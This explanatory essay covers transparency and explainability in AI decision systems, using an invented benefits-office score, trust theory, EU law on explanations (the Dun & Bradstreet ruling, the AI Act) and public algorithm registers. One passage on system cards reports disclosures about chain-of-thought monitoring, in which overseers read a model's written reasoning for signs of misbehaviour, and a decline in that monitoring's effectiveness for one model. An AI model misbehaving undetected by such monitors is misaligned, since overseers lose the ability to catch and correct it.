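# Transparency and Explainability in AI: Oversight, Plain Explanation and Public Trust

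## What transparency and explainability mean, and why each is expected to build trust

Transparency and explainability are requirements that governments, companies and researchers place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that make or support decisions about people. Tax authorities may use such systems to pick returns for inspection, banks to decide on loans, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Transparency means designing and running a system so that others can oversee its operation. Explainability means translating its workings and decisions into a form that people can understand and evaluate. Policy documents commonly present both as ways to win public trust.

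Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) arrived at these two definitions in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, while comparing 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and campaign groups. They identified 47 principles and sorted them into eight themes, such as privacy, fairness and accountability. Transparency appeared in 72% of the documents and explainability in 78%. Both belong to a theme that also includes telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and 94% of the documents contained at least one principle from that theme.

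Nearly everyone who writes AI principles endorses these ideas, but that gives an official little practical guidance, partly because different authors use the words differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, uses "transparency" to mean first disclosing that an AI system is in use, and then helping people understand how it works. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* adds that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary data, so an auditor could not rely on the word to mean access to the system.

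Specialists also get the terms wrong. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) contains a correction to its mislabelling of a well-known classification by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. Lipton uses "interpretability" as the umbrella term for both transparency and explanations produced after the fact.

Part of the confusion may come from the metaphor of knowing as seeing, which Larsson and Heintz (2020) point out in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*. It makes a "transparent" system sound like one that people understand, and a "black box" sound bad before anyone has examined it. But people can look at a system and learn nothing. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) lists equating seeing with knowing among the basic mistakes in the ideal of transparency, and adds that too much information can make it harder for users to detect errors.

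### An invented benefits office

Suppose that a benefits office gives every claimant a score and investigates anyone who reaches 50 points. The score depends on three inputs, that is, three pieces of information about the case. L is 1 if the claimant has reported income late, A is 1 if she has changed address, and S is 1 if she is self-employed; otherwise each is 0. The formula is:

Score = 10 + 20L + 10A + 5S + 20LA

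The last term multiplies L by A, so it adds 20 points only when a late report and a change of address occur together. There are eight possible cases.

| Late income report (L) | Change of address (A) | Self-employed (S) | Score | Does the office investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | No |
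| 1 | 0 | 1 | 35 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 | Yes |

A claimant with all three has a score of 65. Without the last term, her score would be 45 and the office would not investigate her. Self-employment adds 5 points but never changes whether the office investigates.

Affected people and overseers both have an interest in this formula. An affected person, such as the claimant, is someone about whom the system makes or supports a decision. An overseer, such as an auditor, court, regulator or journalist, has the task or the power to examine the system and act on what they find.

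Suppose the office now gives an auditor the source code, the formula and five years of case records. The auditor can recompute every score, ask where the 20 points for a late report came from, and count how many investigations found anything. In its letter to the claimant, the office tells her only that it has selected her file for review, so she has no explanation even though the system is transparent.

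A system can also explain its decisions without being transparent. Suppose the office buys the system from a company that keeps the formula secret, and the company's software adds a sentence to each letter: "We are checking your claim because you reported income late and changed your address." The claimant can challenge that if, for example, she reported on time and the office lost the form. But an auditor cannot see how the scoring works, and so cannot check whether the explanation is true of her case or anyone else's.

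Publishing a formula this short would largely achieve both transparency and explainability. Real systems can have thousands of inputs and millions of internal weights, and publishing those would make a system more transparent without explaining how it reaches its decisions.

### Can an explanation stand in for openness?

An office that can offer visibility or explanation without the other will be tempted to offer whichever is easier. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue in *Reclaiming transparency* that something similar has happened across the whole debate about AI, where explanation has displaced visibility and oversight has suffered.

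They say transparency originally meant that outsiders receive the minutes, data or code and examine them for themselves. They call this the logic of disclosure. Under the other logic, communication, whoever holds the information keeps it and gives outsiders an account of it instead. Their example from outside AI is the European Central Bank. When pressed to open up, the bank answered that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, which let it keep control over what it released.

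Engineers often explain a complex AI model by building a simpler one that approximates its behaviour. The simpler model may weight the inputs differently, or even use different inputs, and its builder has considerable freedom to choose which reasons to emphasise. The builder is often the company that sells the system, and nobody outside checks the explanation. Once an explanation is available, opening the system itself to inspection starts to seem unnecessary, so the company can keep its trade secrets.

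There is an obvious reply, which is that opening a system achieves nothing if citizens cannot read what is inside. Busuioc and her co-authors answer that disclosure never depended on every citizen reading everything. Journalists, academics and campaign groups read on other people's behalf and act as "fire alarms" that bring in parliaments, regulators and courts. Their opening case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm at the tax authority disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them that they could not get at the algorithm's inputs. It is hard to see how a better-worded letter would have put that right. (The article analyses a draft of the European Union's AI Act, and the law adopted in 2024 differs from the draft. The argument about explanation does not hang on the difference.)

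In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) observes that people explain themselves to one another without revealing their inner workings. A person explaining why she left a job offers a reformulation suited to what her listener wants to know, without giving access to her neurons or even her thoughts. Esposito takes this idea from the social theorist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication never transfers thoughts from one mind to another; each side makes its own sense of what the other offers. On this view, an explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate.

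If that is all people ask of each other, Esposito argues, it is a double standard to ask machines to expose the process behind their conclusions. Software can use a separate procedure to produce an explanation afterwards and tailor it to the person who asked. In her view, the original system can therefore stay complex. This removes a trade-off that many engineers take for granted, in which a system must become simpler, and so perhaps less accurate, before anyone can explain it.

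Not everyone accepts the separation. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats explainability as a further requirement that can be met only once transparency is in place. Esposito seems right that explainability does not logically depend on transparency, since the letter in the second version of the benefits office is useful to the claimant even though the formula stays secret. But her argument offers no way to tell a good letter from a merely plausible one. She accepts that the information in an explanation will usually differ from the information the machine used, and this difference is what worries Busuioc and her colleagues.

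The comparison with people also overlooks that a court can check a human caseworker's stated reason for a decision against the file, but has no file to check when the system is closed. Esposito herself warns that a successful explanation shows only that people can make sense of it and doesn't guarantee that they will use the results well. An office that followed only her advice could send people clear explanations of decisions made with a bad formula.

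### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of the enthusiasm for transparency and explainability rests on the expectation that they will build trust. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls both crucial for building it. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects definitions of explainable AI, one of which describes the field as explaining algorithmic decisions in non-technical terms in order to make people trust them.

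The goal of building trust is ambiguous because trust and trustworthiness are different. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or an institution when something could go wrong. Trustworthiness is whatever makes that reliance reasonable, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone actually relies on the system. According to *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023), trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it, because trust also depends on other factors, including the expertise and personality of the person trusting.

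*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the distinction precise. A person always trusts a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. For example, a claimant may trust the benefits office to keep her data private but not to choose its investigations fairly. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by making the system better or worse at keeping the contract and seeing whether trust changes.

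Their example is a program with an attractive screen design. Well-funded teams tend to build both good screens and good models, so people who trust the program will often be right. But if they trust it because of the design, their trust is unwarranted even while the program works, because they would trust it just as much if someone crippled the model.

This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change how well the system works, and measure trust again. For the benefits office, a researcher could replace the formula with one that picks claimants at random. If claimants who read the office's letters trust it just as much afterwards, the letters have produced only confidence, unconnected to how well the system works. A single questionnaire cannot detect this because it records how much people trust the system, not why. Asking people about a system that cannot hurt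 them does not help either because, according to Jacovi and his colleagues, there is no trust to measure without some risk to the person.

More trust is therefore not always an improvement. If the office's score picks out the wrong people, the best result is for claimants to distrust it. Warranted trust rises when a system is right and falls when it is wrong, so a measure that only raises trust fails at its purpose.

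### The route through oversight

There are two accounts of how a citizen might come to trust a system like this one. The first requires almost no understanding on her part. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) gives the fullest version of it, starting from the observation that the public is subject to AI more than it uses it. Most theories of trust in AI imagine a user who inspects a particular system, weighs the risk and decides whether to adopt it. But a benefits claimant may not know that a score exists, could not assess it if she did, and cannot decline it. She also could not realistically check every automated system she meets in a year.

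People already cope with this problem elsewhere, by trusting the arrangements that surround a thing they cannot judge. For the benefits office, the route would run as follows:

1. The office documents the scoring system and keeps it open to inspection.
2. An overseer with the right skills and enough resources examines it.
3. That overseer has the authority to make the office correct a fault, or stop using the system, and to impose a penalty.
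4. The public can see that all this goes on.
5. Citizens rely on the office without knowing the formula, because they expect that someone would have caught a serious fault.

Knowles and Richards take from the sociologist Anthony Giddens the idea that an institution rests on signs people can read, rules backed by sanctions, and agents with the power to apply those rules. They argue that trust grows when the institution's representatives visibly act on these. They therefore recommend that authorities announce when they have found and withdrawn a harmful system, so that the public can see the rules being applied. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether such news reassures or alarms people.

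Knowles and Richards also claim that explainable AI has "no direct role" in promoting public trust. In their view, auditors need to understand how a system reaches its results, but telling the public about its inner workings could even erode trust by suggesting that citizens have to do the checking themselves. This argument seems persuasive for a general leaflet about how the scoring works, but it is weaker for the claimant who has just learned that she is under investigation. Knowles and Richards want people to be able to challenge an AI system, in court if necessary, and she can hardly do that without knowing what the office holds against her.

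This route assumes that someone competent is actually inspecting the systems, which a right to inspect does not guarantee. Busuioc and colleagues describe how regulators under the draft European law might fail to use their wide formal powers because they would be short of staff and expertise, have a great many systems to cover, and hear about malfunctions chiefly from the companies that supplied the systems. Confidentiality rules could then prevent regulators from telling the public what they had found.

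Either half of the assumption can fail without the other. An auditor's careful work may make the system more trustworthy without raising trust, if citizens never hear about it. Trust may also rise because the office displays a certificate issued without any checks, even though the system is no more trustworthy than before. That trust is unwarranted by the test of Jacovi and his colleagues.

### The route through understanding

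The other account starts with the claimant's letter and draws on procedural justice, a theory that psychologists developed long before anyone scored benefit claims by computer. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, define the field as the study of people's own judgments about whether a procedure is fair. Those judgments depend on how the authority decides, meaning whether people get a say and whether the decision-maker is neutral. They also depend on how it treats people, meaning whether it respects them and whether its motives seem trustworthy. People who judge the procedure fair tend to regard the authority as legitimate, which in this theory means that they feel obliged to obey it and have confidence in it.

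This is useful in practice because it can hold even for people who lose. A claimant who dislikes an investigation may still accept it if she thinks the office conducted it properly. In *Governing Amid Diversity*, Tyler traces the idea to 1975 studies by Thibaut and Walker and applies it to government in general. The paper tests whether citizens' views of how fairly a government makes decisions affect its legitimacy among people who differ in ethnicity, income and ideology.

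*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to algorithms. A thorough and candid explanation from the office lets the claimant assess the logic of the decision. If she finds that logic fair, she becomes more likely to regard the outcome as fair too. The general theory then predicts that she will accept the decision and trust the office. The paper presents this as a plausible extension of research on human decision-makers, and then tests it.

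There are reasons to be cautious about the extension. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* found that legitimacy depended most on whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about members of the public, and less on how fairly they thought the courts made decisions. An explanation of a score mostly addresses the fairness of the decision-making. A clear account of a claimant's 65 points can show her how the office decided, but it does not give her a hearing, and it gives her little evidence that anybody cares about her.

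She may also understand the reasons perfectly and think they are bad. For example, she may not see why moving house should count against anyone. For an explanation to raise her trust, she has to approve of the procedure it describes. Jacovi and his colleagues include this condition in their account of trust that comes from understanding. They require that the person grasp the system's true reasoning and that this reasoning match her own idea of how such a decision ought to be made. If it doesn't, an honest letter ought to lower her trust, and the office should not count that as a failure of the letter.

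The assumption most likely to fail is that the explanation is true. People judge the procedure described in the letter, which may not be the one the office used. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this danger, repeating Lipton's warning about explanations that are merely "comforting stories". Suppose the claimant with 65 points reads that the office is checking her claim because she is self-employed, and that it reviews self-employed people's claims to make sure they receive the right amount. The letter is polite and easy to follow, and she may well find the reason fair. The theory predicts that she will trust the office more, just as it would if the reason were true. She cannot tell that the reason is false. An auditor with the formula could find the error in seconds by subtracting the 5 points for self-employment, which still leaves her with 60.

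## Who must be told what: legal duties to overseers and to the people affected

An official who runs a scoring system has at least five audiences, and each can do something different with what it learns. A regulator or court can order the office to change the system or stop using it, but needs enough material to judge whether the system is lawful, including material the office would rather keep private. An auditor usually cannot order anything and depends on someone handing over the formula and case records. A caseworker who opens a file marked "65 points" has to know what the score is supposed to predict and when to disregard it. The claimant can correct a wrong fact or dispute the decision if she knows that the office used a score, which facts about her went into it and which of them mattered. Members of the public can complain to a representative or a newspaper, but only about systems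 they have heard of.

No single document would serve all five. European Union law divides the duties roughly this way, as a dispute over a mobile phone contract shows.

### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her too great a risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide that information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

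The company had given her only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough.

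CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

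The information the company sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that what the company had told her was wrong. It asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, how much CK was entitled to know and what should happen if that information included a trade secret.

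### What the applicant receives

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the right to meaningful information as a right to an explanation. A person can require the organisation to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people in the applicant's position state their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly until they understand the reasons for it.

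An organisation can therefore fail by sending too much information or too little. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must still be able to understand which of her data the system used, even if the calculation is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the idea behind counterfactual explanations.

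If the benefits office's claimant with 65 points had the same right, a letter containing only the office's formula would probably not satisfy it, because most claimants could not use the formula. A better letter would say that the office selected her because she reported income late and changed her address, and that it would not have selected her without both of these. It would also say that the office considered her self-employment, but that this did not change the outcome. These statements are all accurate under the formula.

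The words "actually applied" rule out the soothing letter that blames her self-employment, even if it is clearly written. They also mattered in CK's case, where the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result of the "actual" profiling if the Vienna court confirmed that this result differed from the one the company had given her.

But the judgment does not give CK the means to prove an explanation false. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it herself. The Court of Justice replied that she can check her own personal data under a separate part of the same article, which gives her access to them. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK is therefore entitled to a true explanation, but may have to rely on somebody else to check it.

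### What goes to an authority or a court

The second half of the ruling deals with material that CK may not be allowed to see. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case, and the result should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

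The case therefore treats explanation and oversight differently. CK receives a short explanation that she can understand, and a formula alone is not enough. The authority can receive the formula and a year of other people's scores, and nobody has to make either readable for a lay person. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, and binds their staff to professional secrecy.

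The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should use the secret material to check independently that the company's explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice gave that authority or court the narrower task of deciding how much the applicant may see. An official who has the formula could easily check the explanation as well, and she has the investigative powers to do so. But if she only weighed secrecy against access, she could approve a false explanation.

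The right is also slow to enforce, and few people would persist for years over a phone contract, as CK did. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of February 2025, and the case then still had to go back to Vienna.

The GDPR right applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice read the first condition broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. The benefits office opens an investigation automatically at 50 points, so the first condition seems easy to meet. It is debatable whether an investigation affects a claimant significantly enough to meet the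 second, and the case would be much stronger if the office also stopped her payments. The right might not apply at all if a caseworker really considered each file before deciding.

### The AI Act's duties, reader by reader

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as access to essential services, which plausibly covers a score that decides whose benefits to investigate. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider (here, the software company) and the organisation that uses it the deployer (here, the benefits office).

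A simple formula may fall outside the Act. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". If officials chose the points, it is doubtful that the system infers anything. If a computer learned them from past cases, the Act is much more likely to apply. The GDPR has no such threshold, so the office cannot avoid explaining a decision by using simpler software. The rest of this section assumes that a computer learned the points.

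Most of the paperwork is for overseers. The provider must write technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies with the Act. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the deployer's duties. The office must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities. As a public body, it must also comply with the registration rules, and it may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

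Six months is short for a benefits dispute. If a claimant appealed late, the record of her score could already be gone, so the office would be wise to keep logs for at least as long as people can challenge its decisions.

National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, may also request documents. They ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating something like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could get the documents this way without having to persuade the tax authority to release them.

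The document for the caseworker is the instructions for use, which the provider must supply. The office must follow them and assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Austrian regulator RTR adds in *Deployer obligations* that public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights when they first use a high-risk system.

The office must tell the claimant that she is subject to the system. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), she can also obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

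Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the organisation that made the decision. In CK's case, the authority had ordered the credit-scoring company to explain, not the phone operator. An office that buys a secret formula will therefore need a contract requiring the seller to supply the reasons. Article 86 also covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if the machine did not decide alone. Jade Kowalski, a solicitor, reports in *AI Act* (2026) that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. An office could not avoid Article 86 just by having a caseworker sign each decision.

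According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, the new right is unlikely to achieve much because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR. This assessment seems fair for fully automated decisions, since Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It seems too pessimistic for decisions that involve both a person and a score, because the GDPR right is weakest there.

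### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as safety components. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities. An overseer's right to see documentation has little effect in a country that has not yet appointed the overseer. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, names only eight countries that had notified the Commission of their contact point for the Act, three of them provisionally.

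The right to an explanation in Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The deployer's duties start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

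People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the uses in question, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

The claimant faces a second difficulty if the office already uses its system. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030. If these rules are read literally, they also cover the right to an explanation in Article 86, so a claimant scored by an old, unaltered formula might have to wait until 2030 for one.

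For now, her strongest claim is under the GDPR. That law may change too, because a second Omnibus proposal that would amend it was still before the European Parliament when Kowalski wrote in August 2026.

American credit law takes a simpler approach. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of the qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a person or a machine decided, which avoids arguments about what counts as automated. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" can be enough. A benefits letter that followed this rule would list only "late income report" and "change of address". The claimant would know which facts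 to check, but not that correcting either one would have kept her below 50 points.

### Reasons for telling less

Offices often object that people who know the rules will game them. For example, a claimant who is not self-employed, has reported income late and has moved scores 60. If she conceals the move, her score falls to 30 and the office leaves her alone. She cannot conceal the late report, because the office knows when it arrived. If publication leads other claimants to report on time, the office benefits. The risk of gaming therefore depends on the input, and it is greatest where a claimant can hide a fact without changing her behaviour.

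Showing the formula to an auditor creates almost none of this danger, since the auditor is not trying to avoid an investigation. The auditor can also test whether the office's fear is realistic or an excuse for hiding a bad rule. But the office cannot keep the formula entirely secret if it writes honest letters, because claimants who compare them will soon notice that every one mentions a late report and a change of address. To prevent this, the office would have to withhold reasons from the people it investigates. The GDPR permits restrictions on the right only if they are made by law, are necessary and proportionate, and respect the essence of the right.

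Privacy is an easier problem. CK's expert wanted other people's scores because a single case cannot show whether a company applies its rule consistently. An authority can examine those records under a duty of secrecy and tell the applicant what it found without passing on anyone's file. She cannot make the comparison herself, which is a real drawback if she distrusts the authority.

When an organisation cites trade secrecy, it helps to check first whether the information qualifies. EU law protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A formula that a benefits office wrote for its own use would probably not meet the second condition. A software company's formula might meet all three, and confidential disclosure to a regulator then protects the company's investment while still allowing an inspection.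 But confidential disclosure does little for public debate, because professional secrecy may keep the regulator's findings from the public, as Busuioc and her colleagues warned.

The law most readily allows information to be withheld from overseers, as well as from the people affected, in security matters. When police use AI to identify people from recorded images, the AI Act requires them to document each use and show the file to the authorities on request, but lets them leave out sensitive operational data. Data protection authorities keep any separate powers they have under the EU's rules on police data. The exception makes sense for a live investigation, but a benefits office should not expect it to cover a list of claimants who moved house.

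The table lists what the benefits office and its supplier would owe each audience. Its AI Act duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a system that comes into use on or after that date. For an older system that the office leaves unchanged, they start by 2 August 2030. The start date of Article 86 is uncertain for the reasons above.

| Audience | Question | Document owed | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
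| Regulator or court | Is the system lawful, and did the office tell the claimant the truth about it? | Technical documentation, logs and, where the case requires it, the secret formula | AI Act; GDPR (already applies) |
| Auditor | Do the scores follow from the formula, and do the investigations find anything? | The formula and case records | The powers of the authority or court that appoints the auditor, or a contract with the office |
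| Caseworker | What does a score of 65 mean, and when should I disregard it? | Instructions for use | AI Act |
| Claimant | Why did the office choose me, and what can I dispute? | Notice that the office uses the system; on request, a copy of her data and a true explanation in plain language | GDPR (already applies; explanation only if the decision is fully automated and significant); AI Act, including Article 86 |
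| General public | Does the office use such a system, and for what? | An entry in the EU database | AI Act |

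## Publishing records of a system: documentation and public registers

The EU database will list high-risk AI systems. Several governments already keep algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms they use, with basic facts about each. A journalist or a claimant's adviser usually has no right to see a benefits office's formula or case files, so the register entry may be all they have. It helps them only if it contains facts they can check or ask about.

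A useful record covers nine things:

- Purpose: the decision that the system affects, and what happens to the people it selects.
- Legal basis: the section of the law that permits this use, so that a lawyer can check whether it really does.
- Owner: the official who can change the system or switch it off, and how to reach her.
- Training data: the past cases from which a computer learned the rule, their dates, and how they came to be chosen. If investigators used to concentrate on one district, the system may have learned to do the same.
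- Inputs: the facts about each person that the system uses now.
- Measured error rates: how often the system selects people wrongly and how often it misses people it should find, with the date and the number of cases behind each figure.
- Human role: what a person does before the decision takes effect.
- Known limits: the situations in which the system goes wrong, or in which nobody has tested it.
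- Route of appeal: where an affected person can object, and by when.

### From datasheets to system cards

The practice of writing such records comes from machine-learning research. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" for training datasets, which record where the data came from and what it is suitable for. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", which describe a trained model's intended use, performance and limits. Both help people decide whether to use a dataset or model they did not build.

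When AI companies release a model, they now publish a system card, which reports their own tests of what the model can do and how it might cause harm. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it explains its reasoning about how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm.

Companies largely choose what goes into these documents, and they may use the same word for different measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which overseers can read for signs of misbehaviour. All three reported how much reading this reasoning helps, but Anthropic defined its measures differently, so its results are hard to compare with the others'. OpenAI also reported a notable decline in how well such monitoring works for its model GPT-6 Astra,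 which shows that a system card can include results unfavourable to the company.

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information about their main general-purpose model and how they built it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and three others formed a middle group with an average of 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use the models and what effect this has. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model can do well on a test if it has already seen the answers.

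The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the items and made several harder to satisfy. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

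*What Carries Forward?* (2026) avoids the problem of a changing scale by scoring 41 model releases on the same 24 points. These cover pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The average score was 8.9. Between successive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's releases fell from 6 points to 3. Some releases were variants rather than new generations, so these changes don't form a clean trend over time, but they give no sign that companies disclose more with later releases.

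Reporting on what happens after release is also patchy. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) drew on more than 150 documents to assess 13 organisations. The public now has more information than ever about how people use the models, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

A public body that buys a system built on one of these models cannot fill in the training-data field if the supplier does not know, or will not say, what the model was trained on. The body would have to make that information a condition of the contract.

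### How the national registers work

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020 (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*). National governments followed. The table gives recent counts for three of them and for the nearest German equivalent.

| Country | Started | Entries | Is entry compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | December 2022 | 1,507 in mid-2026 | Government policy treats it as a duty; in 2025 parliament was still asking about a duty in law |
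| United Kingdom | November 2021 | 133 in mid-2026 | Yes, for central departments and arm's-length bodies |
| Canada | November 2025 | 409 in the first release | The main study of the register mentions no duty |
| Germany (federal platform MaKI) | January 2025 | 115 active systems in May 2026, and 205 that are planned or being retired | No |

Dutch public bodies write their own entries for the Algorithm Register on a standard form, with sections for general information, responsible use, how the algorithm works and metadata. In one entry, the health inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it decide which new healthcare providers to look at first. The entry classes the tree as an "impactful" algorithm and records that it is in use and has had a data protection assessment. The benefits office's formula would fit the form easily, since it is also a short set of rules for deciding whom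 to check.

The Dutch register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a Dutch government letter to parliament (2025), and more than twice as many 18 months later. By June 2026 it had 513 participating organisations, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The justice and asylum ministries describe registration as a duty, except where publication would damage, for example, a criminal investigation. The Dutch government told parliament that organisations keep an internal record in those cases.

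The British scheme is called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes it as a template and a public repository. By the end of 2025, government departments had published a record of every tool within the standard's scope that they had identified by that March. Their promise to do so left out their agencies, even though the duty to publish covers many of them.

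Canada presented its register partly as a way for departments to avoid building the same system twice. An entry lists the system's name, purpose, users, stage of development, data sources and supplier, and whether the system uses personal information.

### Systems that never appear

Nobody can tell from the number of entries whether a register is complete, because there is no full list to compare it with. In December 2024 the campaign group Open State Foundation (2024) estimated that Dutch public bodies had published only 2% of their impactful algorithms, a figure that depends on an estimate of how many exist. The tax authority's figures are firmer. The Dutch government reported to parliament that in mid-2025 the authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35, while customs had published all 48 of its own. The service that pays childcare benefits, the subject of the Dutch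 scandal, expected to finish publishing in 2026.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in Canada's register. They counted what the fields contained, then coded the descriptions using a framework for how public bodies combine algorithms, procedures and human judgment. One researcher did the first round of coding and the others discussed it, but they did not calculate how often they agreed, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretation.

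Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appeared in the register. Some of the others may use no AI, but the researchers also could not find Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses in processing visa, study and work permit applications. They acknowledge that it might be listed under another name, but an applicant who searched for the name she had read in the newspaper would still not find it.

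The systems that people most want to know about may be the most likely to be missing from public registers. Peljto and her colleagues found no entries from Germany's federal police or criminal police on the two platforms they examined, despite credible reports that law enforcement uses AI. They also cite earlier criticism by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

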